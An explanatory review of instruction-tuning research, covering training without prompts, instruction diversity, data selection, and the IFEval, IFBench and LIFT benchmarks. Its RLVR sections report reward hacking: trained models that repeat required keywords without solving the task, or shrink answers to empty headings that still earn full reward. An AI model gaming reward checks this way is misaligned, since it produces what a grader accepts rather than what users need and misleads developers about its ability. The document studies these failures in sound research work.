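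The table shows how often a model judge preferred each model's answer to one from the same base model trained on LIMA in the usual way. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
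| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

To explain the success of training without prompts, Hewitt and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gives to two answers. Let $y$ be the demonstrated answer to prompt $x$, and $y'$ the answer to some other prompt. They counted how often

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x).$$

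This was true 80.4% of the time for the Llama 2 base model and 77.4% after ordinary training on LIMA. The base model was therefore already as good at matching answers to prompts. It fails to answer because it gives other continuations, such as a second question, even higher probability. Training that makes answers in general more likely is enough to make it give the right one.

The results for the narrow tasks are more surprising, because a poem is a bad answer to most prompts. The model trained on poems still wrote ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. The model trained on maths problems also answered general questions, but usually ended with four hash marks and a number, as its training answers did. The exception was the chess model, which wrote chess games in response to almost everything. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all games open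 with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the answer very predictable.

They could even get a base model to follow instructions without any training. They wrote three rules by hand and used them to adjust the probability of each next word $w$:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repeated words, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With all three rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the model trained on poems. With any one rule removed, it won between 10% and 16%.

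Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because the other base models might already have seen instructions with answers in pretraining. OLMo's developers had not deliberately added such data, and the results were similar.

These experiments help explain how InstructGPT could answer requests in French and about code after training on so few such requests. But a win rate of 15–30% still means the judge usually preferred the model with broader training. Comparing whole answers also shows little about whether a model would obey an unusual requirement, such as avoiding a certain word.

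### How many rules a small model needs

The best-known evidence that variety is essential comes from a much simpler setting. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small models to rewrite strings of letters. Each instruction was a rule for replacing one string with another. For example, aa → bac means "replace the first aa with bac", which turns caaba into cbacba.

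This setting let the researchers vary the number of rules while keeping the amount of data fixed at a million examples. A model would see 5,000 examples of each rule with 200 rules, and 100 of each with 10,000. The researchers tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each rule they had seen. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, with a sharp change at around 400 rules.

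A likely reason is that a model trained on a few hundred rules can memorise each replacement separately, while for a model trained on thousands it is easier to learn the general operation. Zhang and colleagues don't explain where the threshold lies, and it moved when they changed the inputs. With 500 rules, models got at most 7% of a test right when the string to be replaced always occurred the same number of times in the training inputs. When the number of occurrences varied, accuracy rose to 62%.

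In another test, some rules did not apply to their input, and the model had to return the input unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned every input unchanged, so they were correct only when the rule did not apply. A test with many inapplicable rules would have made them look partly competent.

Training on many rules was not enough if they were all of one kind. The researchers trained separate models on rules with repeated letters (such as aaabbbccc), repeated patterns (abcabc), and mirrored patterns (abccba). None of these models could apply less restricted rules, and combining the first two kinds did not help. When the training data included all three kinds and enough rules, models could apply rules that fitted none of the patterns. Similarly, thousands of prompts written to a few templates may add less variety than their number suggests.

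When a few rules were very common and most were rare, models trained on 1,000 rules became much worse at applying new ones, but those trained on 10,000 or more were barely affected. According to *Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), a longer version of the work, an uneven mix in effect reduces the number of rules the model learns from. Training on many kinds of request can therefore offset some prompt shift, at least in this setting.

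### Why the threshold does not apply to large models

These small models are weak evidence about large language models because they had no pretraining. They had to learn what replacing a string means from the examples, whereas a large base model was already trained on many edits, corrections and lists of instructions. Zhang and colleagues had to invent a harder task for Llama 2 7B because such models can already replace strings.

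A developer also can't use the threshold to decide how many kinds of prompt to collect. All the rules apply the same operation to different letters, so a person might describe the whole experiment as one task. By that standard, Hewitt and colleagues' 571 poems also represent one task, yet training on them was enough for Llama 2 to start answering general questions.

Variety can still matter for pretrained models when the task is difficult for them. In a harder task, Llama 2 had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by moving each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. Replacing "cat" with "dog" and moving each letter one place would give "eph". After training on a few instructions, the model correctly copied sentences that did not contain the word but could not do the replacement and encryption. It improved when trained on more varied instructions.

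In *Only-IF*, Zhang and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a rule of algebra, such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, and a long expression containing something like $(2x+5)^2 - (3y-6)^2$. The model had to find the part that fitted the rule and rewrite it. The researchers chose a task that the model did badly before training. With the number of training examples fixed at 50,000, training on a wider variety of rules made the model more accurate on rules it had not seen.

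The two sets of results are compatible if a few demonstrations can bring out a skill the base model already has, but a model needs varied demonstrations to learn a new skill in a general form. The experiments differ in too many other ways to test this directly. If this explanation is right, the harm from a coverage gap depends on what the base model can already do, so the same gap might seriously harm a small model but not a large one.

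### When the instructions never change

Narrow training can also damage an ability a model already has. Lin, Sang and colleagues studied this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on 3,981 positions, each with the correct move, and every prompt told the model to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right". They then changed the commands, for example by telling the model to write 1 for up and 2 for down.

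Models trained in this way solved almost none of the puzzles with new commands. Earlier researchers had taken similar failures as evidence that SFT makes models memorise. Lin and colleagues suspected that the models could still find the right moves but had learned to ignore instructions that never changed during training. They gave the models prompts with the new commands but scored the answers by the old ones. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate returned to 93%, so the model was choosing good moves but writing "up" when the prompt asked for "1". The models had used the new commands properly early in training but lost this ability as training continued.

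The researchers then replaced the four commands with random words that differed from one example to the next. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved. For the last two rows, the training answers also included written reasoning.

| Training data | Original commands | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
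| Varied commands | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| Fixed commands, with reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
| Varied commands, with reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 40 |

Varying the commands solved the problem of new commands but did not help with harder puzzles. The same happened in a card game where players combine four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. When the prompt gave their value as 5 or 7, Qwen succeeded about a quarter of the time, and training with varied values raised this to about 70%. But when they counted as 12, higher than any number in training, variety raised its success only from 7% to 9%. Adding written reasoning to the variety raised it to 90%. Variety seems to help mainly with the features of the prompt that vary in the training data.

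The Sokoban failures seem to conflict with the poetry model's ability to write prose, but one difference is how closely the new prompts resemble the training prompts. Hewitt and colleagues found that their maths model fully adopted its training style only on prompts that looked like maths problems. A Sokoban prompt with renamed commands is nearly identical to a training prompt, so the model gives the response it learned. This suggests that the riskiest gaps may be requests that closely resemble common ones but differ in one important detail. InstructGPT's trouble with false premises fits this pattern, since a question with a false premise looks like any other question. However, evidence from two games and two models is not enough to establish a general rule.

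### Choosing a subset of the training data

The disagreement matters in practice to developers who already have a large dataset, because training on a well-chosen part of it takes less compute. If LIMA is right that a small set of good examples is enough, they should lose little by doing this. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) compared five ways of choosing 10% of a dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on either the chosen examples or the full dataset, using two sets of synthetic prompts, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM.

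When a model judged the answers, every subset did better than the full data, with a win rate 8 to 31 percentage points above its loss rate. The subsets also led on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. The full data did better on IFEval, which uses a program to check requirements such as a length limit or a required keyword.

| Model and dataset | IFEval score, all the data | IFEval score, best 10% subset |
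|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WizardLM | about 53 | 52.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WizardLM | 50.9 | 48.5 |

This conflicts with the idea that a small, excellent dataset is enough, and shows how Zhou and colleagues could have missed the problem. They measured the effect of quantity by having ChatGPT grade how helpful the answers were. Han and Huang's judge rated the models trained on less data higher, so its ratings would not have revealed that those models were worse at meeting explicit requirements. LIMA's early difficulty with structured answers also suggests that a small, excellent dataset is not enough.

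Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on coverage and scale than other abilities do. Their experiment can't separate coverage from scale, because the subsets may have lost whole kinds of requirement, or the models may have needed more practice with the same kinds. Each model went through its data three times, so models trained on the full data also had about ten times as many training steps. It would have helped to test a model trained on a random 10% of the data on IFEval, or to use a test such as IFBench, whose constraints are left out of training.

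Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, looked at coverage more directly. Many selection methods favour examples that are difficult for the model, on the theory that it will learn more from them. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, these methods often did no better than random selection. Pandia and colleagues suspected that the difficult examples came from too small a part of the dataset. They grouped similar examples into clusters and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Greater divergence correlated with lower accuracy, with coefficients between −0.71 and −0.90.

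Those correlations probably exaggerate the effect of coverage. They combine subsets of different sizes, from 1% to 75% of the data, and a very small subset usually diverges more and produces a worse model. Pandia and colleagues say they have not shown that coverage causes the difference.

They also tried selecting examples by coverage alone. To choose 500, for instance, they divided the data into 500 clusters and took one example from each. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 7B on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a large public mixture of training data. MMLU consists of exam questions, BBH of reasoning problems and HumanEval of programming tasks.

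| Method | MMLU, 1% of data | MMLU, 25% | BBH, 1% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| Random | 60.9 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Examples with the highest loss per token | 61.6 | 61.7 | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |

Training on all 50,000 examples gave 62.2 on MMLU, 48.5 on BBH and 45.9 on HumanEval. For exam questions and reasoning, 500 examples chosen for coverage were almost as good, much as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted. For programming, even a quarter of the data left the model well short of the full result. Choosing for coverage also didn't always beat choosing at random. With 5% of the data, random choice did better on programming, by 36.5 to 31.8. None of the three tests measures whether a model follows explicit requirements, so these results don't test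 Han and Huang's finding.

Another result from November 2026 favours careful selection more strongly. *H-MSAE* (2026) describes a method that selects examples for both quality and the range of concepts they cover. Models of three sizes trained on 50,000 examples selected this way from Tülu 3 scored higher overall than models trained on 50,000 random examples or on the full 939,000. This weighs against the view that leaving out data always does some harm. But the overall score averages nine benchmarks, so it could hide a loss on one ability, as with Han and Huang's subsets, which led on most benchmarks but fell behind on one ability.

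In all these studies, "coverage" means how well a subset represents an existing dataset. A subset that represents Tülu 3 perfectly will still lack whatever Tülu 3 lacks. To find those gaps, a developer has to compare the data with something outside it, such as a record of real use or a description of what the model should be able to do.

### Looking for gaps before training

In *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present GoalCover, a Microsoft method for developers who are training a model for a particular purpose. The developer states a goal, such as answering medical questions for doctors. A language model asks clarifying questions, perhaps about which specialties matter, and then divides the goal into subgoals.

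Another model call scores every training example against every subgoal, from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for a direct demonstration of the skill, and explains the score. If $A(x_i, y_i, s)$ is the score of example $i$ for subgoal $s$, the score of the whole dataset is the average:

$$\bar{A}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i, y_i, s)$$

Where the average score is low, a model summarises the explanations for the low-scoring examples, describes what seems to be missing and suggests what to add. It can also write new examples to fill the gap.

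To check that the scores respond to real gaps, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used keywords to remove all examples about a subject, such as those mentioning "cardiac" or "heart", and measured the scores again. For this check, they wrote the subgoals in advance instead of having a developer work through the questions.

| Examples removed | Matching subgoal | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
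| Bills about healthcare | Healthcare terms | 0.232 | 0.022 |
| Bills with sums of money | Preserving sums of money | 0.577 | 0.400 |
| Code for machine learning | Machine-learning libraries | 0.090 | 0.076 |
| Code for the web | Web frameworks | 0.141 | 0.128 |
| Questions about cardiology | Cardiology expertise | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Questions about drugs | Drug information | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The researchers report an average drop of 25.6% for the matching subgoals and 2.1% for the others. The six drops in the table actually average about 32%, largely because of healthcare, but in every case the matching subgoal fell the most. The scoring model can therefore identify which examples concern a subject. This test is fairly easy because the researchers removed examples by their vocabulary. It also doesn't show that a model trained on the remaining data would lack the skill.

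A low average is also an unreliable sign of a gap, because it depends on how much unrelated material the dataset contains. If 500 of 1,000 examples demonstrate cardiology perfectly and the rest are irrelevant to it, the average is 0.5. Adding 9,000 examples about law lowers it to 0.05, even though the cardiology examples are still there. The 30 conversations that greatly improved LIMA's conversational ability made up only 3% of its training data, so even with perfect scores they would have raised the average for conversation by about 0.03. For a general assistant with hundreds of subgoals, nearly every average would be low. Counting the examples that score above some level would avoid this problem, though the developer would still have to decide how many are enough.

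Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tested whether the scores help in training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-3-14B to summarise financial reports, with another model grading the summaries from 1 to 5. The model scored 3.21 before this training, 3.77 after training on 9,216 original examples and 4.12 after training on the 4,375 that GoalCover's scores favoured. Relevant data clearly helped, but the improvement came from removing examples rather than filling gaps.

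The evidence that filling gaps helps is weaker. Adding 2,209 synthetic examples aimed at the missing skills raised the overall score from 4.12 to 4.20. But the score improved for only one of the ten kinds of input graded separately, which included central-bank announcements and very long documents. It did not change for three and fell slightly for the other six.

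## 2023–2026: testing models on instructions left out of training

A developer who adds examples to fill a gap needs to know whether the model has learned the missing skill or only the added examples. A held-out evaluation can help by testing the model on something the developer kept out of training, but the gaps it reveals depend on what was kept out.

### What a test can hold out

| Held out | Example | Gap it can reveal |
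|---|---|---|
| Examples | A random fifth of the annotators' prompts | None of the three, only whether the model memorised its training examples |
| Users | Prompts from customers who have none in the training data | Prompt shift between customers of the same service |
| Annotators | Rankings by people who produced no training data | Answer mismatch, but only where annotators disagree with one another |
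| Tasks | All translation datasets | A coverage gap for a whole task |
| Constraint types | Every prompt with a word limit | A coverage gap for one kind of requirement |
| Value ranges | Word limits below 100, after training on higher ones | A coverage gap within one kind of requirement |

Holding out random examples is the easiest test to set up but the least informative, because the test has the same gaps as the training data. The InstructGPT paper held out users and annotators, and the FLAN paper held out tasks. From 2023, researchers increasingly studied constraints, which are requirements that a prompt places on the answer, such as a word limit. Constraints are convenient because a researcher can add one to almost any prompt, and a program can often check whether the answer meets it.

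### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints from a list of 25 types, such as length limits, required or forbidden words, a set number of bullet points, writing entirely in capital letters and avoiding commas. The list leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone" because people disagree about what counts as meeting them.

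The researchers constructed the prompts rather than collecting them from users. They added one to three random constraints to each of a set of simple requests, used a model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then edited the results by hand. This process produced some strange prompts. For example, a question about who built the first artificial ice rink must be answered in less than 487 words, although a dozen would be enough.

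IFEval has two scoring methods. Under strict scoring, a program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring allows for harmless additions, such as an opening line like "Sure, here it is:" or asterisks that make text bold. The program makes eight versions of the answer, using every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line, including removing nothing. If $a$ is the answer, $c$ a constraint and $t$ one of the eight ways of editing the answer, then

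$$\text{loose}(a, c) = \max_t \ \text{strict}(t(a), c),$$

where a score of 1 means the answer meets the constraint and 0 means it doesn't. Under either method, researchers can report the share of constraints met or the share of prompts for which the model met every constraint.

Suppose a prompt asks for a note telling tenants that the lift will be out of order on Friday. The note must have at most 25 words, contain no commas and end with the exact phrase "Thank you for your patience." A model answers in three lines. The first is "Sure, here is the note:", the second is "The lift will be out of order on Friday. Please use the stairs." and the third is the required phrase in bold, with two asterisks on each side.

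| Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| At most 25 words | Met, with 23 words | Met |
| No commas | Not met, because of the comma after "Sure" | Met when the program removes the first line |
| Exact final phrase | Not met, because the answer ends in asterisks | Met when the program removes the asterisks |

Under strict scoring, the model meets one constraint out of three and fails the prompt. Under loose scoring, it meets all three and passes.

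Loose scoring can also be too generous, as Zhou, Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If the limit were 15 words, the full answer would be too long, but removing its first and last lines would leave 13. The program would accept the length of that shortened version and the final phrase of a different version that kept the last line. The answer would pass even though no single version met every constraint.

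Neither method checks whether the answer does what the user wanted. A model that wrote only "Thank you for your patience." would get full marks under strict scoring, even though it told the tenants nothing about the lift.

In late 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller model from Google, did so in 43.1% and 47.0%. Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because some researchers report one of these measures and others combine them. Han and Huang, for example, averaged the strict and loose scores for prompts and for constraints.

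### IFBench

By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that many developers generate training data for this skill. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B, for instance, combined synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's own list. IFEval tests such a model only on new examples of constraint types it was trained on. High scores are also hard to interpret because, according to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), several of the test's prompts have requirements that no answer can satisfy.

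Pyatkin and colleagues therefore made IFBench, a test with 58 new constraint types. Some came from people outside the team who described constraints they had tried with models, and the researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They attached most of the constraints to unreleased WildChat prompts, so neither the prompts nor the constraint types should have been in any model's training data. About a dozen types are complete requests in themselves, such as listing the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order. People checked that each constraint made sense with its prompt, and the final test had 300 prompts.

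Models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench. The table shows three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from Ai2, the institute that led the work on IFBench. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
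| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Final model | 82.4 | 28.9 |

### Overfitting or harder constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its 25 constraint types without learning to follow constraints in general. But the researchers also set out to include challenging constraints in IFBench, such as using only words with a prime number of letters, or alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. A careful person without practice would struggle with these but could easily avoid commas, which is one of IFEval's constraints. Without human scores on both tests, it is hard to know how much of the gap between models' scores on them comes from IFBench being more difficult.

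Tülu's scores fit the difficulty explanation fairly well. Between SFT and the final model, they rose by similar amounts, 9.6 points on IFEval and 8.2 on IFBench. If the later training had taught the model only IFEval's constraints, its IFBench score should have stayed about the same. The gap between the tests was already 52 points after SFT. However, Tülu's developers also generated training data for this skill, so the SFT model may already have practised IFEval's constraints. The later training also removed about 35% of the failures on IFEval but only 10% of those on IFBench.

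IFBench's constraint types also differ greatly in difficulty. After DPO, Tülu scored 45.3 on counting, 35.2 on formatting, 13.3 on rules about sentences and 7.0 on rules about words. All four types were meant to be new to the model, so newness alone does not easily explain the differences.

The best evidence of overfitting comes from Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They built training data from 433 of IFEval's prompts and tested models on the other 108, so the test prompts were new but used the same constraint types. With DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 71.2 to 90.7 on the held-out IFEval prompts but only from 26.5 to 32.0 on IFBench. Testing only on the held-out IFEval prompts would have led a developer to greatly overestimate how well the training worked on new constraints. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained in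 the same way, improved more on IFBench (13.9 points) than on IFEval (7.4 points).

Some IFBench constraints could help separate the two explanations because they resemble constraints in IFEval. For example, IFEval has minimum and maximum word counts, and IFBench has a range with both. Overfitting would be the likely cause if models often failed these similar constraints, while difficulty would be a better explanation if most failures involved primes and syllables. Pyatkin and colleagues break down their results only by broad category, so this comparison remains to be done. Both causes probably contribute, but the evidence does not show that overfitting accounts for the whole 50-point gap.

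### Training with a program as the judge

A program that checks constraints can also provide rewards for training, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program replaces the reward model that scored InstructGPT's answers. The model being trained then learns to produce whatever the program accepts, which may differ from what the user needed.

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further constraint types for training, called IFTrain. They combined these and IFEval's types with prompts from Tülu 3's SFT data, usually producing 60,000 to 100,000 training prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each one. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the standard form of their training method, GRPO, gives the answer the weight

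$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers meet a prompt's only constraint and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful answer has a weight of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive weights and lowers that of answers with negative weights. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

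The researchers started from the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| The same model after RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After RLVR with an added quality reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The paper's introduction gives Tülu's IFBench score after RLVR as 45.9. This is probably a mistake, since the results list 45.9 as a Qwen model's score.

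The 19-point gain on IFBench shows that training on some constraints helps with others, but many of IFBench's constraints closely resemble those in IFTrain. IFTrain has a constraint that requires a palindrome, and IFBench has one that requires ten. Both require the model to copy the text between two positions, counted in characters in IFTrain and in words in IFBench. One constraint, which puts a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, is on both lists. Tülu improved most on constraints about words, from 7.0 to 48.1, and several of the closely related constraints are in that category. The new types are therefore a weaker test of generalisation than the same number of unrelated types would be.

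Another comparison from the same paper shows that a model can improve on IFEval without improving much on new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues trained one version of Tülu with GRPO and another with additional DPO on the same prompts. The GRPO version scored 10 points higher than the DPO version on IFEval but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench.

Reasoning before answering seems to help with new constraints. Three base models that the researchers trained to reason first all scored higher on IFBench than related models that had already been through SFT and preference training, but slightly lower on IFEval. For example, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.7 on IFBench and 87.8 on IFEval, compared with 45.9 and 89.1 for the instruction-tuned version. This also suggests that difficulty matters, since planning should help most when a constraint is hard to meet. However, the two groups differed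 in more than reasoning.

Failures can also come from trying to do the task and meet the constraint at the same time. IFBench has a second version in which the model receives a finished answer and has to rewrite it to meet a constraint. After single-turn training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.7 on this version and 45.9 on the standard one. The two versions use different data, so this gap only roughly indicates how much easier rewriting is. Mixing both kinds of prompt in training raised the standard score to 54.8.

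### Leaving out categories and number ranges

Pyatkin and colleagues removed one category of constraint at a time from the training data to test the effect of particular gaps. IFEval scores fell the most when they removed constraints on length or keywords. Scores barely changed, remaining at about 90, when they removed constraints on capital letters or on formats such as bullet points.

A likely reason is that the starting model was already good at some of these skills. Before RLVR, it scored 94.2 on formats and 82.9 on capital letters, compared with 79.3 on keywords and 68.6 on length. This fits earlier evidence that a coverage gap does less harm where the model already has the skill. But the researchers report each category's effect on the whole test, so the size of the effect also depends on how many of the test's constraints belong to that category.

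Another experiment kept the constraint types the same and changed only the numbers. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range consistently scored lower than those trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did about as well as those trained on the test's range, and often better. Learning to obey a limit of 30 sentences therefore does not fully teach a model to obey a limit of 5. This gap is easier to fix than a missing constraint type, because a program can insert new numbers into existing prompts.

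### Meeting the constraints and neglecting the task

Tülu's AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points during RLVR, while its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by only one or two. In one example, the prompt posed a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required at least 972 words, several keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

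To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that rated the general quality of each answer. An answer that earned 1 for its constraints received a total of 2 if its quality rating was above a threshold and 0.5 if it was not. An answer that met no constraint received no reward, however good it was. The change recovered most of the AlpacaEval score but lost most of the gain on IFBench, where the score fell from 44.6 to 30. The researchers describe the loss as slight, which is fair for IFEval but not for IFBench, which tests new constraints.

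In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and measured its answers to prompts kept out of training. After 180 steps, the model was earning the full reward, but its median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. After 390 steps, the median was 18 words, and 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. Some contained only the required words, and others were empty headings or one phrase repeated many times.

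Their alternative, LIFT-Train, bases part of the reward on the answer's content. Each task is to write a document on a topic, usually from an outline. For example, one section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the championships began. A program checks the first two requirements and a judge model checks the third. Models trained this way still wrote answers with median lengths of about 390 to 530 words, and none of their high-scoring answers had fewer than 30 words.

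The LIFT tasks differ from IFTrain's in topic and layout as well as reward. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on LIFT tasks without outlines, which look more like IFTrain's prompts, and again found no collapse in length. This makes the content reward the most likely explanation, though the topics still differed.

The judge model is too lenient. People reviewed 305 of its decisions and found 78 answers that failed the requirement, 45 of which the judge had accepted. When it was given the whole document instead of the relevant section, it accepted 68 of the 78. A model could probably learn to exploit this with enough training.

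The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores, converted to percentages, after 180 steps of each kind of training. LIFT-Bench is the test that accompanies LIFT-Train. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench use instructions and grading criteria written by people outside the LIFT project.

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
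| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set helped most with the test designed alongside it. LIFT-Bench covers topics absent from LIFT-Train but uses the same constraint types, so the 40-point gain is a result on held-out examples. Scores on the two outside tests changed by at most two points. LIFT-Train seems to prevent the worst reward hacking, but these results offer little evidence that it teaches models to follow unfamiliar instructions.

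Rewarding models for meeting constraints can also affect their performance on tasks that have none. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on IFTrain and then tested them on competition mathematics. The models solved fewer problems, even with 32 attempts at each, and increasingly stated an answer before working it out. The researchers also controlled how answers began and found that the opening affected the chance of success. The training may therefore have mostly changed how the models started their answers, leaving much of their mathematical ability intact. The study had only one training run for each setup.

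### Constraints on one part of an answer

Users often want an instruction to apply to only part of an answer, such as when they ask for a French summary at the end of an English report. A few constraints in IFEval and IFBench apply to a particular paragraph or sentence, but most apply to the whole answer. In LIFT-Bench's outlined tasks, each constraint applies to one section and the program or judge checks only that section, so a document with French in the wrong place would fail.

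Goldstein and colleagues compared these tasks with others that had no outline and in which every constraint applied to the whole answer. The table shows average scores as percentages.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88 | 65 |
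| GPT-5 nano | 59 | 71 |

The leading models did much better when each constraint applied to a section, although those tasks had far more constraints in total. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since outlined tasks give 10% of the marks for reproducing the outline, but this would add only three points for a model that met 70% of the other requirements. The researchers also did not check whether the constraints in a task contradicted one another, and contradictions may cause more trouble when all the constraints apply to the same text.

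GPT-5 nano showed the opposite pattern, probably because it had trouble keeping track of so many constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues left a section's own constraints alone and added more elsewhere in the document, GPT-5 nano's score on that section fell by an average of 5.5 points at each step, compared with 1.5 for GPT-5.5 and 0.4 for Kimi K3. A test with one or two constraints per prompt could therefore miss problems that a small model has with longer requests.

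### What the rise in IFBench scores means

Scores on IFBench have risen considerably since 2025. In late November 2026, *IFBench Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, listed Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers 294 prompts five times, and an answer passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt under loose scoring.

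Much of this progress had happened by May 2026, when Ai2 reported that Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% on IFBench. Ai2 also reported that IFBench still separated the leading models, although most tests stopped being useful within about six months. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index of model ability because the test no longer distinguished leading models well enough.

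The rise could mean that models have become better at following instructions in general, or that developers have trained them on similar constraints. IFTrain and the IFBench checking programs are public, so developers can easily do such training, and Pyatkin and colleagues showed how much it can raise a small model's score. Developers seldom publish enough about their training data to show which explanation is right.

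The May results suggest that general ability is not the main factor. Scores clustered by developer. Recent Gemini models scored 77–78% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while the leading Claude models scored 54–59%. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training for coding or tool use rarely improves this kind of instruction following. If he is right, the high-scoring models probably had more training aimed directly at it.

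Results on LIFT-Bench give some support to this explanation. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 scored at least 17 points higher than every Claude model in Ai2's comparison, but on LIFT tasks with constraints on the whole answer, it scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's advantage may therefore be limited to the kinds of constraint IFBench tests, although Opus 4.8 is newer than the Claude models in Ai2's comparison.

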